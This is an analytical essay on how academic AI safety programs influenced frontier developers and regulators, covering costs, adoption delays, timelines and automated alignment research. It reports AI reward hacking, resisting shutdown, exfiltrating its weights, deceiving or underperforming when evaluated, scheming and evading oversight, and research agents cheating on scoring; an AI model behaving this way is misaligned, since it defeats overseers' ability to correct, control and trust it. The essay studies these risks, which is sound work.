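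A shared test can also keep a field working on a convenient problem. Cullen and colleagues give three attractions of studying small mathematical changes to an input, none of which is that real attackers prefer such changes: many kinds of system are vulnerable to them, the attacks are easy to construct, and the size of a change roughly matches how noticeable it is to people.

AutoAttack works on image classifiers, so developers can't run it directly on a chat model, but they have kept the practice of adapting the test. Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. It reports results against an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan, which Zico Kolter co-founded, with separate figures for single and repeated attempts. The difference can be large. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance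 that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 63%.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a similar principle in its rules for assessing a model before mitigation. Outsiders may try much harder to bring out a dangerous ability than Google's testers did, so the tests have to be cautious. Google makes an exception for a model's ability to do AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone else to try harder at that than it does.

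The glossary of the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of general-purpose AI, describes an outside attacker who doesn't work for a state as roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and good equipment, but no prior access to the company. This description probably draws more on ordinary computer security than on research on adversarial examples.

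### Reward hacking in system cards and training rules

A cleaning robot that dumps its dirt and picks it up again is an old textbook example of reward hacking. The term became common after 2016, when researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley included it in a list of practical safety problems. Later that year, OpenAI showed a boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon hitting targets for points and never finished the race. Academics supplied exact definitions several years later, along with a theorem on when a proxy reward is unhackable.

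By then the problem was turning up in products. The reward hacking section of Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that both models tailored code to the expected test answers about two-thirds less often than their predecessor. OpenAI's 2026 training guidelines go further and recommend that developers repair tasks so that a hack earns no reward. The concept has therefore affected both measurements and decisions about training. Strauss and colleagues count reward hacking among the areas that AI companies rate as highest risk, and warn that such areas will stay underexplored unless researchers study systems in use.

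The companies measure whether the model passed a check in a way its designers would reject. The academic definition that compares a policy's true reward with that of a base policy is harder to apply, because nobody has written down the true reward for helping a programmer.

Credit for the theory is also hard to assign to a single university. Russell lists the paper with the hackability theorem among CHAI's publications for 2022–23, under an affiliate, David Krueger, who was then at Cambridge. Its first author was at Oxford, so Berkeley, Cambridge and Oxford could each count it.

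CHAI also contributed the "imitation" software library, which Gleave, Toyer, Russell and seven others published in November 2022. It contains tested versions of three methods of inverse reinforcement learning, three of imitation learning, and the 2017 method of learning from comparisons. Researchers comparing a new method with these can use the same code, which removes one common source of misleading results and has made academic experiments easier to compare. However, the library is designed for simulated robots and games, companies train language models with different software, and there is no visible sign that it changed how frontier models are trained.

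### From the off switch to "loss of control"

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing mentioned turning off the power as a way to keep machines in a subservient position. Stephen Omohundro, working outside a university, argued in 2008 that a machine with almost any goal would resist being turned off. Nate Soares and colleagues, mostly at MIRI, addressed this concern in 2015 by proposing criteria for corrigibility, and the Berkeley group published its off-switch game a year later.

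Company policies now address the loss of human control over AI models. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) said it had expanded its framework to cover misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Axios covered the change in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). METR's example of a company policy, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), uses nearly the same words as Google DeepMind, defining loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

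Lawmakers have adopted the broader term, "loss of control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, find it in California's Senate Bill 53, in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and in the EU code. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code requires developers to always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

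Apollo Research complains that policymakers have to act without "an actionable, shared understanding" of what "loss of control" means. One company could test whether its model obeys a shutdown command in a sandbox, another could test whether its model can copy itself to an outside server, and both could say they had assessed loss of control. California's law avoids this problem by using harm as the trigger, requiring a report when a loss of control kills or injures someone. So far, "loss of control" is the clearest case of a concept that has mainly supplied a word. There is a real duty to assess it, but the concept doesn't specify what to measure.

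The EU code is more useful where it names a specific event. If a model transfers its own weights out of secure storage, or the developer has good reason to suspect it did, the developer must send the authorities an initial report within five days. The code also lists AI models among possible "insider threats", along with disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Developers can act on both passages without agreeing on a theory of control.

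These passages treat shutdown as something for the operator to enforce. None of them includes the off-switch game's central idea, that a machine should defer because it is uncertain about what people want.

### Instrumental incentives and a rule for release

Omohundro's argument also covered acquiring resources and protecting one's goals. In 2012 Nick Bostrom at Oxford developed it into the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones. In 2021 Alexander Turner at Oregon State University and colleagues, including Rohin Shah, proved a version of this. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or avoid it and choose among three others. If its reward for each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution, there is a three in four chance that the best outcome requires avoiding shutdown. A trained model's goals aren't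 drawn at random, so the theorem doesn't establish how likely a real model is to resist shutdown. Everitt and colleagues' diagrams later let researchers look for such incentives in a particular system.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* shows how an idea of this kind can come to affect a decision. The first version dealt mainly with people misusing models. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added the risk of a system deliberately undermining human control, and proposed monitoring for a basic ability in "instrumental reasoning" that would make this possible. Version 3.0, from September 2025, still described the relevant warning levels as exploratory and illustrative. They had no explicit criteria for accepting the risk, so the framework didn't specify what should happen if a model reached one.

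Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, changed this. It has a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness (roughly, the ability to get around oversight and to understand one's own circumstances). According to Google, a model at this level is acceptable for outside release or high-risk internal use only if either safeguards have reduced the risk of significant harm enough or the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Its weights must also be adequately protected, unless Google judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

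Here a concept clearly changed a decision, at least on paper. The rule leaves a lot of room for judgment, and Google admits that its assessments are partly subjective. The requirement to reduce harm or show good tendencies doesn't apply to further development, even though some risks already appear at that stage. The level measures whether a model could undermine control, while a causal influence diagram shows whether it would gain by doing so. Incentive analysis could help assess a model's tendencies, but Google's summary of the rule doesn't call for it.

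### Goal misgeneralization

A model can learn the wrong goal even if the reward is correct. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, some of them at MIRI, described this possibility in 2019. Lauro Langosco, Krueger and colleagues demonstrated it in work first released in 2021, and gave it its present name, goal misgeneralization.

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so an agent that learned to seek the coin would have earned the same reward as one that learned to run to the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made this much rarer.

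In this experiment, the designer's reward correctly favoured the coin throughout, so the problem is distinct from reward hacking. The experiment also shows why a single score can mislead. Suppose an agent reaches the end in 90 of 100 new levels but collects the coin in only 20. A clumsy agent that keeps falling into pits could also score 20% on coins. Measuring skill and goal separately shows that the first agent is competent but pursues a different goal, which is usually more dangerous than clumsiness.

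In 2022 Shah and others at DeepMind found a milder case in a language model that had learned from examples to ask for missing numbers before working out a sum. The model still asked at least one question when no number was missing.

Lawrence Chan of CHAI helped bring the idea to the companies by writing *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* with Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, and Sören Mindermann. They argue that advanced models could learn goals that extend well beyond their training and then seek power to pursue them.

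The influence of goal misgeneralization on rules is harder to find than that of the other four concepts. The closest passage in the EU code is the glossary's entry on external validity, which suggests that developers document how a test environment differs from the real world and how varied it is. This advice would be useful to anyone testing an agent in CoinRun levels where the coin is always in the same place. But statisticians and social scientists used the term "external validity" long before CoinRun existed, and a developer could follow the entry without having heard of goal misgeneralization. The concept has changed how some researchers design experiments, but there is little evidence of influence beyond that.

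### Russell and the EU's AI Act

In CHAI's progress report dated 31 May 2023, Russell and his staff claim that his involvement was "instrumental" in getting recommender systems treated as high-risk in the EU's AI Act.

The Act was still a draft at that time. According to Deloitte (2023), the compromise text of 11 May listed the recommender systems of very large online platforms as high-risk. The European Parliament adopted the entry in June as Amendment 740 (reproduced in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), which covered systems that very large social media platforms use to recommend content made by users. The Parliament then had to negotiate with the member states, and the final list of high-risk systems, in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, doesn't mention recommender systems.

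CHAI's claim may therefore be true of the Parliament's draft, but it is wrong about the law. Even if the entry had stayed in the law, it wouldn't bind anyone yet, because a 2026 amendment, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

The neighbouring entry remained. It covers AI systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, and would rarely apply to an ordinary recommender, because the company intends the system to get clicks. A law that classifies systems by their intended purpose can therefore miss an incentive to change users' opinions, which is the kind of effect incentive analysis was designed to find.

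CHAI's account of a US Supreme Court case needs a similar correction. CHAI senior scientist Jonathan Stray co-wrote a brief arguing that platforms' liability should depend on whether they contributed to harm, whatever type of algorithm they used. CHAI's progress report says the brief came up in oral argument. The justices declined to decide how the law protecting platforms applies to recommendations, although the report suggests that they agreed with the brief's position on liability for users' speech.

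Russell may have had a more lasting effect on a definition. From January 2023 he met several times with officials of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to discuss revising its definitions of AI. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives". The version it adopted in November 2023 refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", and the final AI Act uses the same phrase. The change fits Russell's view that a machine's objective may not be the one people meant to give it. Many other experts also took part in the revision, so how much he influenced it is unknown.

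Meetings alone are weak evidence of influence on legislation. Russell met Senator Blumenthal's staff in April 2023 and testified before the senator's subcommittee that July, two years before Blumenthal co-sponsored the bill on loss of control. Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified at the same hearing.

### How much credit the universities deserve

Threat models came from cryptography, Omohundro and MIRI worked outside universities, and company researchers helped make reward hacking a standard term. Companies also use their own research in writing their rules. Google DeepMind says that the "harmful manipulation" category it added in September 2025 builds on its studies of how generative AI manipulates people. This is consistent with Strauss and colleagues' finding that three of the companies lead in safety citations.

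The formal versions of these ideas have also had less effect than the informal ones. The EU code defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including when a model detects that it is being evaluated and underperforms. Francis Rhys Ward, Everitt and colleagues had published a formal definition in 2023, based on causal diagrams, under which a system deceives only if it intends to. The code's definition is easier to apply because assessors don't have to establish intent, but it may also classify a model as deceptive when it is only consistently wrong.

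Formal work can help people who never use the formulas by showing which informal claims hold up. How much it helped depends on how soon companies would have reached the same point without it. They would probably have discovered reward hacking quickly, because their own agents began to cheat on programming tests. Academic research has a stronger claim to credit for adaptive testing. Bad defences kept passing weak tests for years, and the people who published those defences had little reason to look for a test that would break them.

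## What the programs cost

A concept or tool that justifies spending $10 million may not justify spending $200 million. None of the long-horizon programs has a single budget, because a doctoral student may be funded by a university fellowship one year and a government grant or a donor's gift the next. But several funders have published the amounts of their largest grants, which help in estimating the rest.

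### What the funders paid

CHAI's main donor was Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker. In August 2016 it recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the center under Russell and seven other professors (Open Philanthropy, 2016). It added $200,000 for graduate students and postdocs in 2019 (Good Ventures, 2019), and in January 2021 it renewed its support with $11,955,246 over another five years (Good Ventures, 2021). The three grants total $17.7 million over about nine and a half years, or $1.9 million a year.

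Russell had estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grants were therefore roughly enough to fund the center at its first-year level for the whole period. Russell also had about $2.1 million from other sources in 2016, but he had already committed most of it or soon would.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent much more. DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy in August 2017, a program on the safety of driverless vehicles, drones and other machines that learn. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists a budget of $15.7 million for 2018 and $17.5 million for 2019, and a request for $25.6 million for 2020. The total, including the request, is $58.8 million over three years, more than three times what Open Philanthropy gave CHAI in nearly ten years. The work included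 formal verification and tools for generating assurance cases, which are much the same as safety cases, from a system's design. DARPA was funding this work seven years before OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs.

A second program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), dealt with adversarial examples. DARPA (2019) wanted new defences to replace those built for particular, known attacks. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the work was ending. If GARD cost $10–20 million in each fiscal year from 2020 to 2024, the total was $50–100 million. The total was probably above $50 million, since DARPA tends to spend less on a program as it winds down. In the 2019 budget document, for example, funding for a privacy program called Brandeis falls from $18.9 million to $6.5 million in a year.

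Universities received only part of this money. Intel and Georgia Tech led one GARD team, with Intel as the prime contractor. A DARPA official told DefenseScoop that GARD had produced new algorithms, some of them with Google researchers, and open-source tools that the Pentagon could adapt. This is evidence that GARD researchers worked with a frontier developer, but not that any frontier developer adopted the results.

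The NSF planned to spend $20 million in fiscal 2023 and 2024 on systems that are safe "with high levels of confidence", according to its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). The program would count as a success if developers could explain informally why a system was safe to deploy and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. It excluded research on defence against adversaries. The $20 million may include the $5 million that Open Philanthropy gave the NSF for the program. The NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, or about $1 million each. Only two are clearly about generative AI, and most of the rest concern robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning.

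The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is newer and closer to frontier models. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). The total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, when AISI published *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. If all of it went to those 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000. However, that announcement calls the £27 million "available", while the project's website describes it as already awarded.

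One grant addresses the gap between gradient descent and Bayesian learning. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training algorithm designed to follow a known probability distribution. They will check whether it can steer a model towards a complex, aligned solution when a simpler, misaligned one is available.

### An estimate for each program

These grants don't match the research programs neatly, so a separate estimate has to start from people:

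cost = researchers at any one time × years × yearly cost of each

The NSF allowed its smaller projects up to $800,000 over three years, or $267,000 a year. If this supports two or three doctoral students and part of a professor's time, the full cost is $89,000 to $133,000 per student per year. CHAI's 2021 grant of $2.4 million a year, divided among about 25 doctoral students, comes to a similar $96,000 each. The table uses a range of $90,000 to $130,000.

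| Program | Period | Researchers at any one time | Researcher-years | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified robustness | 2017–2026 | 20–60 | 180–540 | $16–70 million |
| Assistance games and university reward learning | 2016–2026 | 20–30 | 200–300 | $18–39 million |
| Causal incentive analysis, universities only | 2019–2026 | 3–8 | 21–56 | $2–7 million |
| Generalization bounds and theories of training | 2016–2026 | 30–100 | 300–1,000 | $27–130 million |
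| Total | | | About 700–1,900 | $63–246 million |

Only the second row uses a published headcount, CHAI's 25 doctoral students in 2020. The other headcounts are rough guesses, and readers with better figures can redo the multiplication.

The estimate for certified robustness is lower than DARPA's budgets because DARPA also paid for control systems, other kinds of defence and company engineers. Adding those budgets to the table would count some researchers twice. The row for causal incentives excludes DeepMind's costs, although much of the work took place there. Two full-time employees there at $500,000 a year each would add $7 million. Many theorists would have studied why networks generalize even without concerns about safety, so only part of the last program's cost counts as spending on safety.

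Computing probably adds little to these totals, since proofs need almost none and most of the experiments used small networks. It costs more when academics work with language models. The Alignment Project's support includes up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to DIGIT.

### Beside a frontier developer's budget

Training R1's base model took 2.8 million processor-hours, which cost $5.6 million at the rental price of $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed. That is almost exactly the size of CHAI's launch grant. The training figure excludes salaries, failed experiments and all later training.

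Developers in 2026 work on a much larger scale. Running 100,000 processors all year at the same price costs about $1.75 billion, or $4.8 million a day. This figure covers only computing, and it is conservative for a frontier developer today, since xAI had a cluster of that size by the end of 2024. Open Philanthropy's three grants to CHAI would keep the cluster running for less than four days. All the money in the table above would keep it running for two to seven weeks.

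By this standard, none of the programs was expensive. They may still have been poor value, because a cheap program can produce nothing. But a funder who could even slightly improve how developers spend such sums on safety would have little reason to worry about the price of a few dozen doctorates.

### Why researchers' years may cost more than money

A six-year doctorate costs $540,000 to $780,000 at these rates. A donor who regrets funding one can raise the same amount again the next year, but training a replacement researcher takes another six years and a supervisor with time to spare. Most people able to supervise this work already have students or have moved to companies.

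The Alignment Project's first round offers some evidence that good proposals were scarcer than money. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 (about one in eight) after a first assessment, and funded 60 of those. This evidence is weak, because assessors who know their budget may shortlist only as many proposals as they can afford. The number of applications also suggests that many people would do this work if they were paid.

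In 2016, Open Philanthropy was limited more by a shortage of suitable academics than by money. It knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was as focused as Russell on the risks it cared about, so more money could have enlarged his center but could not have quickly produced a second one like it.

### What the same people could have done

The opportunity cost of a program is the value of what its researchers would otherwise have done:

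opportunity cost = years × (value of a year on the alternative − value of a year on the program)

Few people in 2016 would have chosen safety research on language models, which is now the obvious alternative. Even OpenAI found its small experiment with RLHF on language models unpromising in 2017. The choice became much clearer in mid-2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, which could attempt many new tasks after seeing a few examples. But academics could not download GPT-3, and open models of similar size did not appear until 2022. Russell calls the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 a turning point, and after it no safety group could have overlooked language models.

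A center with 25 doctoral students has about 60 student-years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, when the alternative was visible but hard to pursue, and another 100 between ChatGPT and November 2026. These figures are upper limits for CHAI because some of its students, such as Lawrence Chan, switched to it.

CHAI as a whole seems to have changed direction slowly. Russell's report for May 2022 to April 2023 lists five areas of work, and none of them is language models. Only one of the 11 papers listed under graduate students has "language models" in its title. Much of that research must have begun before ChatGPT came out, so the list reflects choices made in 2021 more than those made in 2023.

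The Stanford group that developed DPO shows what academics could do once they turned to language models. It had no frontier model, yet developers of open models were using its method within months. DPO was unusually successful, though, and a fair comparison would include all the forgotten language-model papers from the same years.

How much the programs lost by changing slowly depends on what companies would have done anyway. If a year on language models was worth 1.5 times a year on assistance games, keeping all 100 student-years on assistance games lost the equivalent of 50. If companies would soon have published most of the same results, a year on language models might have been worth only half as much as a year on assistance games, and continuing with assistance games would have gained the equivalent of 50. Any estimate should also include the skills students acquired, since several later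 used them on language models.

### Judging the whole portfolio

Defenders of the programs can reply that nobody in 2016 knew what advanced AI would look like, so it made sense to fund several agendas and expect most of them to fail. On this view, one important success can justify funding all of them, and it's unfair to judge each program as if its funders had known the outcome.

Suppose each of four programs has a 20% chance of a major success. If their chances are independent, the probability of at least one success is

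1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%

The programs' chances of success were probably not independent, because several relied on the hope that precise mathematics would apply to the most capable systems. Suppose this hope had a 50% chance of being right, and each of the four programs had a 40% chance of success if it was right and no chance otherwise. Each program still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 44%. A portfolio that also included other work, such as experiments on the most capable models of the time, would have spread the risk better.

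The argument is a better defense of the original choices than of the later ones. By the renewal of January 2021, six months after GPT-3 came out, a funder could have known much more than was possible in 2016. Continuing to fund research on assistance games may still have been right, but it needed a new justification.

Open Philanthropy funded CHAI mainly because it expected the center to draw more researchers into AI safety, give those already there more time for it, and establish the subject within mainstream machine learning, rather than because of a particular technique. By these aims, the careers of CHAI's graduates matter more than the adoption scale. Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that after two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think CHAI had a reasonably good reputation. That was a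 low bar, because a center can be busy and respected without making any AI system safer.

The portfolio's return depends heavily on how much credit it gets for RLHF, the one technique from this area that frontier developers clearly use:

return per dollar = (B + sV)/C

Here C is the cost of the portfolio, V the value of RLHF to safety, s the share of V that the portfolio can claim, and B the value of everything else the portfolio produced. This calculation assumes that C is $150 million, near the middle of the estimate above. Nobody has measured B or V, so it uses hypothetical values of $75 million for B and either $1 billion or −$1 billion for V. V would be negative if RLHF did more harm by speeding up AI development than good by making models behave better.

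| Share of RLHF credited to the portfolio | Return per dollar if RLHF helped safety | Return per dollar if RLHF harmed safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 10% | $1.17 | −$0.17 |
| All | $7.17 | −$6.17 |

If RLHF helped, the portfolio breaks even at a share of only 7.5%. Two people could therefore agree on everything else the programs achieved and still disagree about whether the programs were worth the cost.

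Giving the programs full credit for RLHF is indefensible, because OpenAI and DeepMind made it work with deep networks and their spending isn't part of the $150 million. Even 10% may be generous, since academics had published the basic loop by 2012, before any of the spending counted here. Adding that earlier success to the portfolio would require adding its costs too, along with those of the other groups that worked on how to teach machines in those years and produced nothing a frontier developer uses.

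## How long adoption takes and whether there is time

Even an inexpensive research program is a poor investment if its results arrive too late to improve developers' decisions. Whether the university programs' results arrive in time depends on how long research takes to reach practical use and how soon AI becomes so capable that later results make no difference.

### Delays in computing and in the safety programs

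The US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, have studied how computing research reaches the market since the 1990s. Their 1995 "tire tracks" diagram, named for its appearance, links university and company research to the industries that grew out of it, including each industry once it earned more than $1 billion a year. The National Research Council's *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology* (2012) and the National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020) both describe incubation periods "of years and even decades". The computer scientist Mark Hill notes that personal computers passed $1 billion in annual revenue in the mid-1980s and $10 billion only in the early 2000s.

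"Years and even decades" is too vague to plan with. The diagram probably overstates the wait for a first use, since a billion-dollar industry appears long after its first product. But like Hindsight and TRACES, it starts from successes, so it leaves out research that has not yet been used.

The safety programs have their own record, though it is short.

| Research | Early result | Later use or test | Years |
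|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from comparisons | Basic loop, 2012 | OpenAI's InstructGPT, 2022 | 10 |
| DPO | Paper, 2023 | Popular open models, 2023 | Under 1 |
| Corrigibility | Criteria, 2015 | Google DeepMind's framework covers resistance to shutdown, 2025 | 10 |
| Causal influence diagrams | Paper, 2019 | MONA tested on a language model, 2025 | 6 |
| Non-vacuous generalization bounds | Small networks, 2017 | Calculated for language models, 2024 | 7 |
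| Convex relaxations | Papers, 2018 | No visible use by a frontier developer | 8 so far |
| Assistance games | Paper, 2016 | No visible use by a frontier developer | 10 so far |

An average of the finished cases would be misleading. RLHF took ten years and DPO less than one, which averages to about five, but assistance games have already gone unused for twice that long and may never be adopted. The rows for diagrams and bounds end with a test on a language model, so those methods aren't in production yet either.

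Even a good result can go unused for a long time if it doesn't fit into current practice. DPO spread quickly because it replaced part of a procedure that developers already ran, on data they already had. Learning from comparisons had no such procedure to fit into in 2012. It needed deep networks that could learn complicated rewards, and then a product whose users cared about the difference.

### Two forecasts of different events

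The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts when AI will take over programming at the companies that develop it. Its milestone, the Automated Coder, is the point at which such a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast, the date by which he sees a 50% chance of reaching this milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In its next update, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again.

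These forecasts depend on METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo now thinks the horizon doubles every four months. He also lowered the horizon he expects an Automated Coder to need, from three-year tasks to one-year tasks at 80% success, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, this change alone moves the Automated Coder's forecast arrival about six months earlier.

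The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, which is a much more demanding event. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

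The median expert saw an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does, they put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, put the 50% date at 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the experts' 50% date to the late 2050s.

Both forecasts could be right. AI might write all of a company's software in 2030 and still be too expensive, or too weak at some other occupation, to count as AGI until 2050. The earlier event may matter more for a safety program, because automated programming could speed up AI development.

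The experts seem to have underestimated progress on software. They predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos on 8 May, before the survey closed. This is a good reason to distrust their near-term forecasts for programming, but a weaker reason to reject the 2050 forecast for every occupation.

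### How much more a slow program must be worth

A simple model shows why the disagreement matters to a funder. Suppose the chance that a result still arrives in time halves every m years:

P(in time) = 2^(−t/m)

Here t is the number of years until the result is ready. For a ten-year program to match a three-year one, its result has to be worth more by a factor of

2^((10 − 3)/m)

Taking m as roughly the number of years from late 2026 to each median forecast gives the following figures.

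| m | Close to the median of | Three-year program in time | Ten-year program in time | Extra value needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Kokotajlo | 35% | 3% | 11 times |
| 4 years | Lifland | 59% | 18% | 3.4 times |
| 24 years | FRI's experts | 92% | 75% | 1.2 times |

A funder who can't decide between m = 4 and m = 24 should average the chances of arriving in time, not the factors. With equal weight on each, the three-year program has a 76% chance of arriving in time and the ten-year program has a 46% chance, so the ten-year program needs to be worth only 1.6 times as much to match the shorter one. Most of the ten-year program's value comes from the possibility that the slower forecast is right.

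Time to adoption should also count toward t. If each result needs another five years to reach a developer, as learning from comparisons did after 2017, the chances at m = 4 fall from 59% to 25% and from 18% to 7%, but the factor of 3.4 between them stays the same. Only the remaining years count, so a program that began in 2016 and is three years from a result should be judged as a three-year program.

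The model has serious weaknesses. It gives the deadline the same chance of arriving each year, if it has not already arrived, while real forecasts often concentrate the probability in certain periods. With m = 24, it implies a 25% chance that the deadline arrives by late 2036, while the experts' conditional forecast reaches 25% in 2039. It also treats a late result as worthless and an unfinished program as having produced nothing, although most of these programs published useful definitions and trained people long before they reached their main goal. Neither an Automated Coder nor AGI is necessarily a deadline, because developers could still adopt a safety method after either arrives.

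Nobody knows how long it will be until AGI, and opinions change quickly. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026), forecasters generally pushed their dates back in 2025, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. A funder who followed these forecasts would have changed strategy twice in less than half the time it takes to complete a doctorate.

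### Automated research on measurable failures

AI may also shorten t by doing some of the research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this with agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (flattering the user's opinions) and reward hacking, in open models with roughly two to seven billion weights.

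Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see their own and each other's scores but not the test questions. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, and kept one further test hidden from the agents.

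The best methods closed from 26% (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. They also improved results on the hidden tests and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The comparison with people is less informative than it looks. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method, but they couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents kept the best of about 150 attempts. The highest of many scores is also likely to be inflated by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the highest-scoring one would appear about five points better than it was.

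For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals 20%. The first figure is an average of the best methods from several runs, and the second is the average of all the human ideas. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human idea. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine, and don't treat the result as a direct contest.

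The agents in the study mostly combined and tuned methods that people had already published, so a larger stock of published methods could make them more useful. For power seeking, 95% of the agents' methods used preference optimization, mostly Stanford's DPO. For sycophancy, 98% used one technique from the literature. Without an initial literature review, the agents closed 21% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 29%, though each condition had only one run.

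All ten faults came with benchmarks, so the agents could test right away whether an idea had worked. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only in work that lasts days, and that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. They also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance.

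### Hundreds of proofs at once

Long-horizon theory has few benchmarks, but a computer can check some of its results. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If a model can produce such results in algebra, it might also produce generalization bounds or theorems about agents' incentives.

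It is still unclear how many of the proofs are correct. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). An OpenAI representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites Retraction Watch. Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The independent panel of mathematicians that advised on the release has not endorsed the findings.

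Some of the best-known claims are also poor evidence of what the standard procedure can do. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists work on the Riemann zeta function and a special case of the Hodge conjecture among the exceptions to that procedure. Even a correct proof may be hard to learn from. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as an editor, he would have thrown it away.

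A lack of proofs seldom held the safety programs back. Robustness certificates and Aligned-PAC already have theorems, but these leave out many real attacks and requirements. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to check whether the assumptions describe a real model and attacker.

Suppose a ten-year program spends four years on proofs and six on finding the right definitions, running experiments and persuading developers. If AI makes the proofs ten times faster, the program takes 6.4 years. With m at four years, its chance of finishing in time rises from 18% to 33%. But if the same progress in AI also cuts m to two years, the chance falls to 11%, below the original 18%.

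### Patience or obsolescence

If forecasts of short timelines are right, a ten-year theory program started now could finish too late, and even results that arrive in time could matter less. If automated researchers can do the same work in weeks by 2030, a university result finished in 2029 will have come only one year early, so the program deserves less credit for it. On this view, people should spend the next few years making automated research trustworthy. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using AI for a huge amount of empirical work, such as testing ways to supervise models and to detect scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. The results would help people decide how far to trust AI with harder research.

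Bowkis and colleagues give the best reason for caution about that plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Research agents share weights, training data and methods, so they tend to make the same mistakes. People who treat the agents' results as independent can reach a false conclusion about safety even when no single piece of evidence is wrong.

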